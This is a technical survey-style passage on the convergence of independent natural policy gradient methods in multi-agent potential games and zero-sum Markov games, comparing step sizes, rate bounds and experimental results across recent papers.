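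The cancellation removes only a player's own action probabilities. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* that the local Fisher matrix cannot remove the other players' action probabilities, which remain inside $\bar A_i$. An action that earns a high reward only in combination with a partner's rare action therefore looks bad until the partner's policy changes.

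### Small steps raise the potential

A single agent improves with every NPG step, whatever the step size, but several players who update at once can all end up worse off. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each earns 1 if they choose different roads and 0 otherwise. Both start with probability 0.6 on the first road and use $\eta=10$. Each driver shifts towards the second road because the other is less likely to be there, so their probability of choosing the first road becomes 0.17, then 0.99, then 0.01. Their expected reward falls from 0.48 to 0.28 and then to about 0.01, and they keep switching roads together indefinitely. With $\eta=0.5$, the probability approaches $1/2$ and the expected reward rises towards 0.5. Fox and colleagues note that large steps can even make multiplicative weights chaotic in potential games.

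To find out how small the steps must be, Sun and colleagues switch the players to their new policies one at a time. Each switch changes $\Phi$ by exactly as much as that player's own value. The change would be a gain if all the others still had their old policies, but some of them have already switched. In a one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, let $e_i$ be the distance that player $i$'s policy moves. The error from the earlier switches is at most of order

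$$\sum_i e_i\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j e_j^2}\;\le\;\sqrt n\,\sum_i e_i^2 .$$

The square root appears because KL divergences of independent players add up, and a KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The gains are at least $\frac1\eta\sum_i e_i^2$, so they outweigh the errors if $\eta<1/\sqrt n$. For two players, the limit is about 0.7. In a Markov game, the limit becomes $(1-\gamma)^2/(\sqrt n\,R)$, where $R$ is the range of the potential earned per time step.

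### What replaces the fixed comparator

The single-agent proof measures progress towards one optimal policy. The Nash gap compares each player's policy with its best reply to the others' current policies. That best reply can change whenever the others update, so progress towards an earlier one may not reduce the gap. In a one-state game, the proof still works against a fixed action, but it bounds only regret, which leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) rather than a Nash equilibrium. Using one Nash equilibrium as the comparator does not help either because, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, a game can have several with different values.

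The proofs therefore rely on the potential alone. It can rise only by a limited amount in total, so it is enough to show that every step raises it noticeably while some player could still gain by deviating. Take a player with two actions in a one-state game. The better action has probability $p$ and is better by $\Delta$, so the player's possible gain is $g=(1-p)\Delta$. A small NPG step raises its reward by about

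$$\eta\,p(1-p)\Delta^2=\eta\,p\,\Delta\,g\;\ge\;\eta\,p\,g^2 .$$

The inequality holds because $g\le\Delta$. If $p$ never falls below $c$, the squared gaps add up to at most about $R/(\eta c)$, so some gap is below $\epsilon$ after order $1/(c\epsilon^2)$ steps. If $\Delta$ also never falls below some $\delta$, the gaps themselves add up to at most $R/(\eta c\delta)$, so order $1/(c\delta\epsilon)$ steps are enough. The two main rates in the literature follow this pattern.

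### Convergence in the limit

Fox and colleagues proved the first theorem. Independent NPG converges to a Nash equilibrium in its last iterate for any constant step size

$$\eta<\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{27\,n^2A_{\max}^2M'},$$

where $M'$ is the largest ratio between two policies' visits to a state. Because $\Phi$ rises except at fixed points of the update, the policies can accumulate only at fixed points. At a fixed point, every action has either zero probability or zero averaged advantage. Suppose the players converge to one that is not an equilibrium. Then some action has a positive advantage there but zero probability. Close to that point its advantage is already positive enough for its probability to rise at every step, so the probability cannot tend to zero.

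The argument requires isolated fixed points. Fox and colleagues state this condition only in a lemma, although their title includes the word "always". The restriction is mild for one-state games because, as *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) notes, equilibria are isolated in almost all potential games.

The limit on the step size is a greater obstacle in practice. With two players, 100 states, 4 actions per player, a uniform initial state distribution and $\gamma=0.9$, it can be as low as $6\times10^{-10}$. The theorem also gives no convergence rate.

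### The rate of order $1/\epsilon^2$

Alongside their bounds for ordinary softmax gradient ascent, Zhang and colleagues proved a finite-time bound for NPG. With $\eta=(1-\gamma)^2/(2nR)$, which is 0.0025 in the same example if $R=1$, the mean squared Nash gap after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{n\,R^2M}{(1-\gamma)^3\,c\,T}.$$

The constants $M$ and $c$ have the same meaning as in the bound for gradient ascent, and the theorem again assumes isolated stationary policies.

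NPG keeps part of its advantage over ordinary gradient ascent. Its bound does not depend on the number of actions and contains $1/c$ instead of $1/c^2$. In the example, the NPG bound is of order $2\times10^8/c$ steps for $\epsilon=0.1$, compared with about $10^{14}/c^2$ for gradient ascent. But the single-agent NPG bound is of order $1/\epsilon$ and contains neither $c$ nor $M$.

A log barrier of weight $\lambda=\epsilon/(2A_{\max}M)$ removes both $c$ and the isolation assumption. Zhang and colleagues then bound the mean Nash gap by $\epsilon$ after a number of steps of order

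$$\frac{n\,A_{\max}RM^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2},$$

which is a factor $A_{\max}$ better than their bound for ordinary gradient ascent with a barrier. The proof shows that no action's probability ever falls below

$$\frac{\lambda}{4\big(\lambda|\mathcal A_i|M+1/(1-\gamma)^2\big)}.$$

In a one-state game with three actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.003$, this floor is about 0.0007. Without a barrier, the probability of the crucial row in the 3-by-2 game fell to $10^{-26}$. With the barrier, however, the players have to take very small steps, and the theorem's step size in the 100-state example is about $4\times10^{-8}$.

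### The rate of order $1/\epsilon$ and the suboptimality gap

Sun and colleagues recover the single-agent order by adding a margin to the bound. Let $\delta_K$ be the smallest difference between the averaged advantages of a player's best and second-best actions, over all players, all states and the first $K$ steps. Actions that tie exactly for best count as one. With isolated stationary policies and $\eta=(1-\gamma)^2/(2\sqrt n\,R)$,

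$$\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\text{gap}_t\;\le\;\frac{2MR}{(1-\gamma)K}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n\,R}{(1-\gamma)\,c\,\delta_K}\Big).$$

Requiring a margin at every joint policy would be a severe restriction. A player's averaged advantages change continuously with the joint policy, so one action cannot overtake another without first tying with it. If ties never occurred, each state would have one best action for the player, whatever the others did. The 3-by-2 game has no such margin because its second and third rows tie when the probability of the first column is about 0.966.

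The theorem requires less than this, because it uses only the margins at the policies the players hold, and discrete steps can jump over a tie. With step size 5 in the 3-by-2 game, row 2 leads by 0.0008 at step 64, and row 3 leads by 0.0011 at step 65. The margin $\delta_K$ is then 0.0008, which depends on where the steps land. Smaller steps usually land closer to the tie and make the bound worse. Apart from constants, the new bound improves on the $1/\epsilon^2$ bound only when $\epsilon$ is below $\delta_K/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.0008 here.

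Sun and colleagues therefore give a version that requires only a positive margin $\delta^\star$ in the limit. After some step $K'$ the margin stays above $\delta^\star/2$, and all earlier steps enter the bound as a constant. The 3-by-2 game satisfies this assumption with $\delta^\star=0.04$, but $K'$ is about 358 because the second player's margin stays near 0.01 until the first player starts to use row 3. The constant therefore covers nearly the whole plateau, and the factor $1/c$ remains. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* makes the related objection that the bound is valid only after an unknown number of iterations.

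When each player has a single best action in every state in the limit, convergence eventually becomes faster than the $1/K$ rate. After $K'$, each step multiplies the odds of the best action against any other by at least $e^{\eta\delta^\star/(2(1-\gamma))}$, so the Nash gap shrinks exponentially. Sun and colleagues cite single-agent work that used a similar margin to prove this kind of eventual convergence.

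Convergence can be fast even when the limit margin is zero. With $\eta=0.5$, the two drivers approach an equilibrium where both roads are equally good, so the margin tends to zero, but their Nash gap still falls by about a quarter per step.

In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, three players with 3, 4 and 5 actions shared randomly drawn rewards. The margin settled at a positive value and $c$ rose to 1. This is expected, because random rewards almost never produce an exact tie at a deterministic equilibrium. The experiment is weaker evidence for games with symmetries, such as the drivers' game.

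### How the number of players enters

The bound of Zhang and colleagues is proportional to $n$. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* reduces this to $\sqrt n$ without a margin assumption, using the more careful count of simultaneous moves described above. It also analyses mirror descent with squared Euclidean distance as the penalty. There the proof adds up the players' movements directly, and $\big(\sum_i e_i\big)^2$ can be as large as $n\sum_i e_i^2$. For $n$ players with $A$ actions each, the sufficient numbers of steps are

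$$\frac{12\,R^2\kappa\sqrt n}{(1-\gamma)^4\,c\,\epsilon^2}\ \text{ with KL},\qquad \frac{288\,R^2\kappa\,nA}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}\ \text{ with Euclidean distance},$$

where $\kappa$ is a mismatch coefficient that never exceeds the number of states.

The Euclidean bound does not contain $c$ or assume that stationary policies are isolated. The KL bound for NPG is therefore smaller only if $c$ is above $1/(24A\sqrt n)$, which is about 0.001 for 100 players with 4 actions each. In the 3-by-2 game, $c$ is far below that game's threshold, and the Euclidean method does converge faster. From uniform play with step size 5, it reaches the equilibrium exactly after 29 steps, while NPG needs about 400. The Euclidean method's projection sets the probability of a bad action to zero without recording how bad it was, so the action can return as soon as it becomes the best one.

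The range $R$ can also depend on $n$. If all players share one reward between 0 and 1, $R$ is at most 1. But if each player has a separate task, the potential is the sum of all rewards and $R$ can be $n$. The KL bound then grows like $n^{2.5}$, even though the players do not affect one another.

For one-state games, *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* avoids $c$ by adding $\tau$ times the entropy to each player's objective. With $\bar r_{i,t}(a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ against the others' current policies, the update is

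$$\pi_{i,t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{i,t}(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,\bar r_{i,t}(a)\big).$$

The exponent $1-\eta\tau$ reduces the weight of old payoffs with each update. From a uniform start, with rewards between 0 and 1, an action's log-probability can be at most $1/\tau$ below another's, whereas in plain NPG this gap can grow without bound.

Entropy also limits how fast the comparator moves, because each player's best reply in the modified game is proportional to $\exp(\bar r_{i,t}(a)/\tau)$ and so changes gradually, and only when the other players move. The rise in the potential bounds the sum of squared movements, so the players can follow their moving targets with a lag that is small on average. The proof gives order $1/(\tau^2\epsilon^2)$ steps for an approximate equilibrium of the modified game. An $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the original game requires $\tau$ proportional to $\epsilon$,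 which raises the order to $1/\epsilon^4$. If all players share one reward, this bound does not depend on the number of players, and it depends on the number of actions only through logarithms. The paper leaves the extension to Markov games open.

The table lists the rates without constants and logarithmic factors. For policy mirror descent, it gives a variant of the bound with the same $M$ as the other bounds.

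| Result for NPG | Step size | Steps to a mean gap of $\epsilon$ | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | $(1-\gamma)^2/(2nR)$ | $nR^2M/((1-\gamma)^3c\,\epsilon^2)$ | isolated stationary policies |
| *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* | $(1-\gamma)^2/(2\sqrt n\,R)$ | $\sqrt n\,R^2M/((1-\gamma)^3c\,\epsilon^2)$ | isolated stationary policies |
| Sun and colleagues | $(1-\gamma)^2/(2\sqrt n\,R)$ | $\sqrt n\,R^2M/((1-\gamma)^2c\,\delta\,\epsilon)$ | isolated stationary policies, margin $\delta$ |
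| Zhang and colleagues, log barrier | order $(1-\gamma)^3/(nM)$ | $nA_{\max}RM^2/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ | – |
| *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, entropy | order $1/\min\{\sqrt n,R\}$ | $\min\{\sqrt n,R\}\,R/\epsilon^4$ | one state |

### Experiments with congestion games

NPG looks much better in the experiments than in the bounds. Fox and colleagues had four agents travel through a network with six nodes, where an agent earns less on a link the more agents choose it. The state consists of every agent's position, so there are up to $6^4=1{,}296$ states. Independent policy gradient took about 2,000 iterations to settle, and NPG took about 50. With five or more agents, policy gradient did not settle within 3,000 iterations, while NPG needed fewer than 100 even with eight agents. NPG was also faster in almost every run of a game that Leonardos and colleagues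 had introduced, with eight agents and four facilities.

Both methods used a step size of $\eta = 10^{-4}$, which favours NPG. The ordinary gradient is scaled by each state's visitation weight, and with over a thousand states most weights are tiny, so it takes much shorter steps than NPG at the same $\eta$. This step size is also at least 170,000 times the limit in Fox and colleagues' own theorem, so the theorem does not explain the result.

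Sun and colleagues repeated the game with four facilities and again found NPG fastest, followed by ordinary softmax gradient ascent and then the methods with direct parameterisation. They searched for the best step sizes for the two softmax methods but used step sizes from earlier papers for the direct methods, so the comparison between the two softmax methods is more reliable than the comparison of either with the direct methods.

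### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended the $1/\epsilon^2$ theory to wider settings. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies games whose reward and transition functions change with the players' policies, as when an AI assistant changes its users' preferences. A solution is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating in the environment those policies create. Independent NPG still converges to such a solution in the limit. Its finite-time bound keeps the factors $1/\epsilon^2$ and $1/c$ and adds a term for how strongly the environment reacts. As before, a log barrier removes the dependence on $c$. In experiments on congestion games, the natural gradient methods handled a reactive environment better than ordinary gradient ascent did.

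Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, drops the assumption of exact advantages and allows a potential that matches the players' gains only up to an error $\alpha$. Each player observes only its own realised costs. The mean Nash gap falls like $T^{-1/4}$ if the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, and like $T^{-2/15}$ if they update after every time step. Both bounds have error terms that do not shrink with $T$ in place of a mismatch coefficient, including one for how strongly a single player's action affects the next state. Etesami's review of the field also reports a rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ for independent NPG with long-run average rewards, given exact advantages.

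*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* shows that the factor $1/c$ is not merely a weakness of the proofs. Follow-the-regularized-leader methods choose the policy that maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty. With an entropy penalty, the method is multiplicative weights, which in a one-state game is independent NPG. For two players with $m$ actions each, these methods can need $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ iterations, more than exponentially many in $m$, even if the required accuracy shrinks only polynomially in $m$. Any upper bound for plain NPG must therefore contain some quantity that can become this large.

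The bound for Euclidean mirror descent, which is polynomial in $m$, is consistent with this. Follow the regularized leader sums the entire history of payoffs, and with some penalties it can stay indefinitely at a strategy that is far from optimal against the current payoffs. Euclidean mirror descent starts each step from the current policy, where a long-unplayed action has probability zero but no payoff deficit left over from earlier steps.

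## Natural policy gradient in zero-sum games

In a potential game, small natural policy gradient (NPG) steps still guarantee improvement, but no fixed policy can serve as the comparator. In a one-state zero-sum game, the equilibrium can serve as a fixed comparator, but one player's gain is the other's loss, so no common improvement offsets the errors. If both players run plain NPG, they move away from the equilibrium.

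### Why the players spiral outward

Let the first player choose $x$ to maximise $x^\top Gy$ and the second choose $y$ to minimise it, where $G$ is the payoff matrix. Independent NPG is then multiplicative weights for both players:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\propto x_t(a)\,e^{\eta(Gy_t)_a},\qquad y_{t+1}(b)\propto y_t(b)\,e^{-\eta(G^\top x_t)_b}.$$

Take an equilibrium $(x^\star,y^\star)$ and add up the two divergences from it, $D_t=\mathrm{KL}(x^\star\|x_t)+\mathrm{KL}(y^\star\|y_t)$. The comparator equation from the single-agent proof, applied to each player, gives

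$$D_{t+1}-D_t=\log Z^x_t+\log Z^y_t-\eta\big(x^{\star\top}Gy_t-x_t^\top Gy^\star\big).$$

The bracket is never negative. It is zero if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, because each player is then indifferent between all its actions when the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. The log-normalisers are never negative either, so $D_t$ never decreases.

For a single agent, the increase in value gives a bound on $\log Z_t$. In a zero-sum game, each player's step would also increase its own value if the opponent kept its policy fixed. But the two players' values always add up to zero, so their sum cannot increase to give a similar bound.

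Matching pennies shows the effect. Suppose the first player plays heads with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.5, and $\eta=0.5$. The first player is indifferent and stays at 0.6. The second earns −0.2 on average from heads and 0.2 from tails, so the update multiplies its odds of heads by $e^{-0.2}$ and its policy becomes about (0.45, 0.55). The total divergence rises from 0.0204 to 0.0254, and the increase is exactly the second player's $\log Z=\log\cosh 0.1\approx0.0050$.

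Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the divergence by about $1+\eta^2$. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it, and in the limit of infinitesimal steps the players circle the equilibrium at a constant divergence. Cen and Chi report that this recurrence occurs throughout the follow-the-regularized-leader family, and they plot it for rock-paper-scissors starting close to the equilibrium.

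### Averaging the policies

The cancellation that ruins the current policies helps their average. For payoffs between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds each $\log Z$ by $\eta^2/2$. Each player's regret over $T$ steps from a uniform start is therefore at most $\log|\mathcal A|/\eta+\eta T/2$, with $|\mathcal B|$ in place of $|\mathcal A|$ for the second player. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel, which leaves

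$$\max_x x^\top G\bar y-\min_y\bar x^\top Gy\;\le\;\frac{\log|\mathcal A|+\log|\mathcal B|}{\eta T}+\eta$$

for the average policies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The left-hand side is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. With the best $\eta$ it shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. In matching pennies the bound is about 0.024 after 10,000 steps.

This guarantee is hard to use in large applications. Averaging two tables of probabilities is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to average the policies of two neural networks. Much of the recent work therefore changes the update so that the current policies themselves converge.

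### Optimistic steps

The divergence $D$ is a convex function of the softmax parameters. When the equilibrium is fully mixed, the players' joint step is perpendicular to the gradient of $D$ at its starting point. The step is therefore tangent to a level curve of $D$, and because that curve is convex, the step takes the players outside it.

Now suppose that each player could respond to the policy its opponent is about to adopt. The step would then be perpendicular to the gradient at the point where it ends, and the same convexity would imply $D_{t+1}\le D_t$. The players cannot see the future, but they can predict it. Extragradient takes a trial step to find out where the opponent is heading. Optimistic multiplicative weights saves the extra evaluation by extrapolating from the last two payoffs:

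$$x_{t+1}(a)\propto x_t(a)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(2Gy_t-Gy_{t-1})_a\big),$$

and likewise for $y$ with the opposite sign. The table compares the two updates in matching pennies, from the same start and with $\eta=0.5$. The first steps are identical because there is no earlier payoff to extrapolate from.

| Step | Divergence, plain NPG | Divergence, optimistic NPG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |
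| 1 | 0.0254 | 0.0254 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.000005 |

Optimism also improves the averaged policies, whose duality gap now shrinks like $1/T$ up to logarithmic factors. For the last iterate, Cen and Chi cite a linear rate with $\eta\le1/8$ when the equilibrium is unique, but the rate depends on unspecified constants of the game. This dependence is unavoidable. Cai, Farina and colleagues showed that no rate for this method's last iterate holds uniformly, even over two-by-two games.

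### Entropy regularisation

Uniform rates become possible if each player also earns $\tau$ times the entropy of its own policy. The modified game has a unique equilibrium, called the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the payoffs divided by $\tau$. As in potential games, the NPG update now raises the old probabilities to the power $1-\eta\tau$, and here this pulls the players inward. In matching pennies, close to equilibrium, a step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. The first term is the pull of the entropy, and the second is the outward drift of plain NPG. The players converge only if

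$$\eta<\frac{2\tau}{1+\tau^2},$$

and even the best step size gives a factor of $1/(1+\tau^2)$ per step. With $\tau=0.01$, the squared distance falls by 0.01% per step.

This small example agrees with the general theory. Cen and Chi report that regularisation without optimism converges linearly for step sizes of order $\tau$. Since $\tau$ has to be proportional to the accuracy $\epsilon$, reaching an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium takes order $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. Optimism removes the outward drift, so the step size $\eta$ can stay constant at up to about $1/4$. Each step then multiplies the error by $1-\eta\tau$, which is a 0.25% reduction for $\eta=1/4$ and $\tau=0.01$, and the number of steps falls to order $1/\epsilon$. Neither result assumes a unique Nash equilibrium.

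Entropy regularization shifts the equilibrium, except in games like matching pennies where the equilibrium is already uniform. If a match on heads pays 2 instead of 1, both players play heads with probability 0.4 in equilibrium. With $\tau=0.1$, they instead settle on probabilities of about 0.409 and 0.393, and one of them could gain 0.017 by deviating.

### Several states: immediate and slow value updates

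In a Markov game, each state $s$ has a payoff matrix $Q(s)$ whose entries are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the players run a matrix-game method in every state, the payoff matrices in earlier states keep changing while the players learn in later states, because the values depend on the policies there. An equilibrium of the whole game is therefore a fixed comparator only for the final matrices.

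The usual repair is to let the values change slowly. Every state keeps an estimate $V_t(s)$ and moves it only part of the way towards the value of the current policies:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_t(s')\big],\qquad V_{t+1}(s)=(1-\alpha)V_t(s)+\alpha\,x(s)^\top Q_{t+1}(s)\,y(s).$$

The value estimate plays the part of a critic and the policies that of actors, although everything here is still exact.

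Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022), studied the effect of the speed of these updates in games of $H$ time steps. With immediate updates, the players use the exact Q-values of their current policies, and running multiplicative weights in every state is then equivalent to independent NPG. With smooth updates, the weight on new values is $(H+1)/(H+t)$ at iteration $t$, so the estimate becomes a weighted average of past values.

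They built a game with two time steps, four states and two actions per player, in which the rewards in the second step are about ten times as large as those in the first. They then fitted a power of $T$ to the duality gap of the averaged policies, for runs of up to ten million iterations:

| Method | Value updates | Step size | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent NPG | immediate | constant | no apparent convergence |
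| Independent NPG | immediate | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-0.31}$ |
| Multiplicative weights | smooth | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-0.57}$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | smooth | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-0.84}$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | smooth | 1 | $T^{-1.00}$ |

The problem arose in the first time step, where independent NPG kept hovering around a wrong policy. In the second time step, where payoffs are fixed, it oscillated but learned about as well as multiplicative weights with smooth updates.

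Averaging cannot remove such an error if the payoffs and the policies fluctuate together. Suppose a payoff alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 while the opponent's probability of the relevant action alternates between 0.6 and 0.4. The products average 0.52, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 0.5. A player that learns from the products therefore learns a slightly different game. Slow value updates reduce how much the payoffs fluctuate, so the discrepancy shrinks.

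The experiment uses one constructed game with a chosen starting point, so it shows that immediate updates can do badly, but not how often. Zhang and colleagues left open whether independent NPG converges in such games. For smooth updates, they prove that if the players' weighted regret is small in every state, averaging the policies in each state separately gives an approximate equilibrium. This result also covers several older algorithms. Optimistic multiplicative weights reaches a duality gap of order $T^{-5/6}$, and a variant where each player keeps its own value estimates reaches order $1/T$, up to logarithms. Both rates assume exact payoffs and apply to averaged policies.

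### All the repairs in one method

Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, combined optimistic updates, entropy regularization and slowly updated value estimates in a method whose current policies converge. Both players update at the same speed, whereas in the method of Daskalakis and colleagues one player updates more slowly than the other. Each iteration does the following in every state:

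1. The first player updates its policy using its payoffs against the opponent's predicted policy $\bar y_t$:
$$x_t(a\mid s)\propto x_{t-1}(a\mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\!\big(\eta\,[Q_t(s)\bar y_t(s)]_a\big).$$
2. It applies the same payoffs once more, starting from $x_t$, to obtain its own prediction $\bar x_{t+1}$. The second player does both steps with the opposite sign.
3. The value estimate moves a fraction $\alpha=\eta\tau$ of the way towards the value of the predicted policies, with the entropy terms included.

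The choice of $\alpha$ is the main novelty. If the values change too fast, the game shifts before the policies can get close to its equilibrium, and if they change too slowly, the policies converge to the equilibrium of an outdated game. An earlier method by Wei and colleagues let $\alpha$ shrink like $1/t$. Here $\alpha$ is constant at $\eta\tau$, the fraction by which the policies' error shrinks per step in a fixed matrix game, so the values keep pace with the policies.

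For $\eta\le(1-\gamma)^3/(32000|\mathcal S|)$, the theorem bounds the duality gap of the regularised game in every state by a constant times

$$\Big(1-\frac{(1-\gamma)\eta\tau}{4}\Big)^t .$$

Reaching an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the original game requires $\tau=(1-\gamma)\epsilon/(2\log|\mathcal A|+2\log|\mathcal B|)$. The table shows how the number of steps then scales, along with the scaling that Cen and colleagues list for other methods, omitting logarithmic factors. In the table, $\rho$ is the starting distribution and $c$ is an unspecified constant of the game. The last column uses 100 states, 4 actions, uniform $\rho$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and omits constant factors.

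| Method | Steps | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient with entropy, unequal speeds | $\frac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lVert1/\rho\rVert_\infty^5}{(1-\gamma)^{14}c^4\epsilon^3}$ | last iterate, one player | $10^{31}/c^4$ |
| Optimistic projected gradient, slow values | $\frac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3}{(1-\gamma)^9\epsilon^2}$ | mean gap | $10^{17}$ |
| Optimistic projected gradient, slow values | $\frac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^5(\lvert\mathcal A\rvert+\lvert\mathcal B\rvert)^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{16}c^4\epsilon^2}$ | last iterate | $3\times10^{28}/c^4$ |
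| Optimistic NPG with entropy, slow values | $\frac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon}$ | last iterate | $10^8$ |
| Value iteration with an inner loop | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon}$ | last iterate | $10^4$ |

The theorem's constants are large. With them included, $\eta$ in the example is at most $3\times10^{-10}$ and the bound is about $4\times10^{15}$ steps. Value iteration has a better bound, but it solves the matrix game in every state to high precision before it updates any value, so the players have to coordinate the switch between the two phases.

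Games with a fixed number of time steps $H$ are easier. The step size can be as large as $1/(8H)$, and order $H^3/\epsilon$ iterations are enough, regardless of the number of states. The payoffs in the last time step never change, so the policies there converge first. The payoffs one step earlier then stop changing, so the policies at that step converge next, and so on back to the first step.

The method is not fully independent, because the value estimate contains the entropies of both policies, so the players have to tell each other their current entropies. They also need exact payoffs for all their actions.

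### Learning from observed payoffs alone

Real players often see only the payoff of the action they took, which is called bandit feedback. An algorithm is uncoupled if the players also don't communicate or see each other's actions. Under these conditions, averaged policies can still reach a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ in matrix games, but the current policies converge much more slowly.

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the first rates. Each player estimates an action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the action's probability plus a small constant, then takes an entropy-regularised multiplicative-weights step. The entropy weight shrinks like $t^{-1/8}$ and the step size like $t^{-5/8}$. The policies follow the slowly moving regularised equilibrium with a KL divergence of order $t^{-1/4}$. The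 duality gap scales as the entropy weight plus the square root of that divergence, so it is of order $t^{-1/8}$. This rate holds with high probability, and it can be improved to $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation.

Cai and colleagues also drop the exchange of entropies in Markov games. If the players can travel between any two states in bounded expected time under all policies, the last-iterate gap is of order $t^{-1/(9+\varepsilon)}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. Without that assumption, they prove a rate of $t^{-1/10}$ for a weaker quantity, the average gap in the states the players visit, computed as if both would play optimally from the next step on. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes $10^8$ rounds at the matrix-game rate and $10^{10}$ at the $t^{-1/10}$ rate.

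Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved a lower bound with a pair of two-by-two games. The first player picks the row and wants to lose as seldom as possible. The entries are its probabilities of losing:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The row player must learn the sign of $\varepsilon$, because any policy has a gap of order $|\varepsilon|$ in at least one of the two games. But the column player's equilibrium is $(1/2,1/2)$ in both games, and against it each row loses exactly half the time, so the row player learns nothing about the sign. If the column player deviates from this equilibrium by $\delta_t$ in round $t$, row 1 loses with probability $1/2+\delta_t/3-2\delta_t\varepsilon$, so the effect of $\varepsilon$ on this probability is proportional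 to $\delta_t\varepsilon$. For the row player to detect this effect by round $T$, the sum of $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$ over the rounds so far must reach a constant.

Suppose the gap shrinks like $t^{-a}$ with $a<1/2$. Then $\delta_t$ is at most of order $t^{-a}$, and the row player must detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-a}$. Each player gets less information as the other plays better, and the sum is of order $T^{1-4a}$, which stays above a constant only if $a\le1/4$.

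This $t^{-1/4}$ bound applies to the root-mean-square gap. For the mean gap, the lower bound is only $t^{-1/3}$, because a player can reveal more by deviating rarely but drastically, which raises the mean less than the root mean square. The argument also fails if the players see each other's actions, because they could then estimate the whole matrix and play its equilibrium, with a gap of order $t^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms.

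Fiegel and colleagues give two algorithms that match their bound up to logarithms. In one, the players alternate between exploring and playing their best estimate, and they need a shared random number to stay in step. The other is a regularised form of multiplicative weights that needs no averaging but requires the players to fix the number of rounds in advance. The later *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* removes both requirements. Its players use mirror descent with a log barrier, with a barrier weight of order $t^{-1/4}$ and a step size of order $t^{-3/4}$. With high probability, the gap is then of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round, up to logarithms. The paper does not compute the constants, which are expected to be large in theory.

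*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same exponent by a different method. It starts from an algorithm whose averages converge and has the players play close to the running average. Phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds, long enough to measure the payoffs accurately even though the players barely deviate from that average. After $t$ phases the gap is of order $1/t$ and about $t^4$ rounds have passed, which gives the exponent $-1/4$. The result covers players who choose from any compact convex set. But each player observes the expected payoff of its mixed strategy rather than the payoff of one sampled action, so the rate is not directly comparable with the others.

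### Games with hidden information

In poker, the players do not see the full state, and slow value updates no longer help. The value of a situation depends on what the opponent believes about the hidden cards, which depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. One therefore cannot solve the later part of the game first and work backwards. In such extensive-form games, the situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and a policy chooses one distribution over actions for each set.

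Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first convergence proof for a policy gradient method in two-player zero-sum imperfect-information games, showing that its best iterate approaches a regularised equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved last-iterate convergence to an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium for three regularised methods: projected gradient, softmax gradient and softmax NPG. The numbers of iterations and sampled games required are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game.

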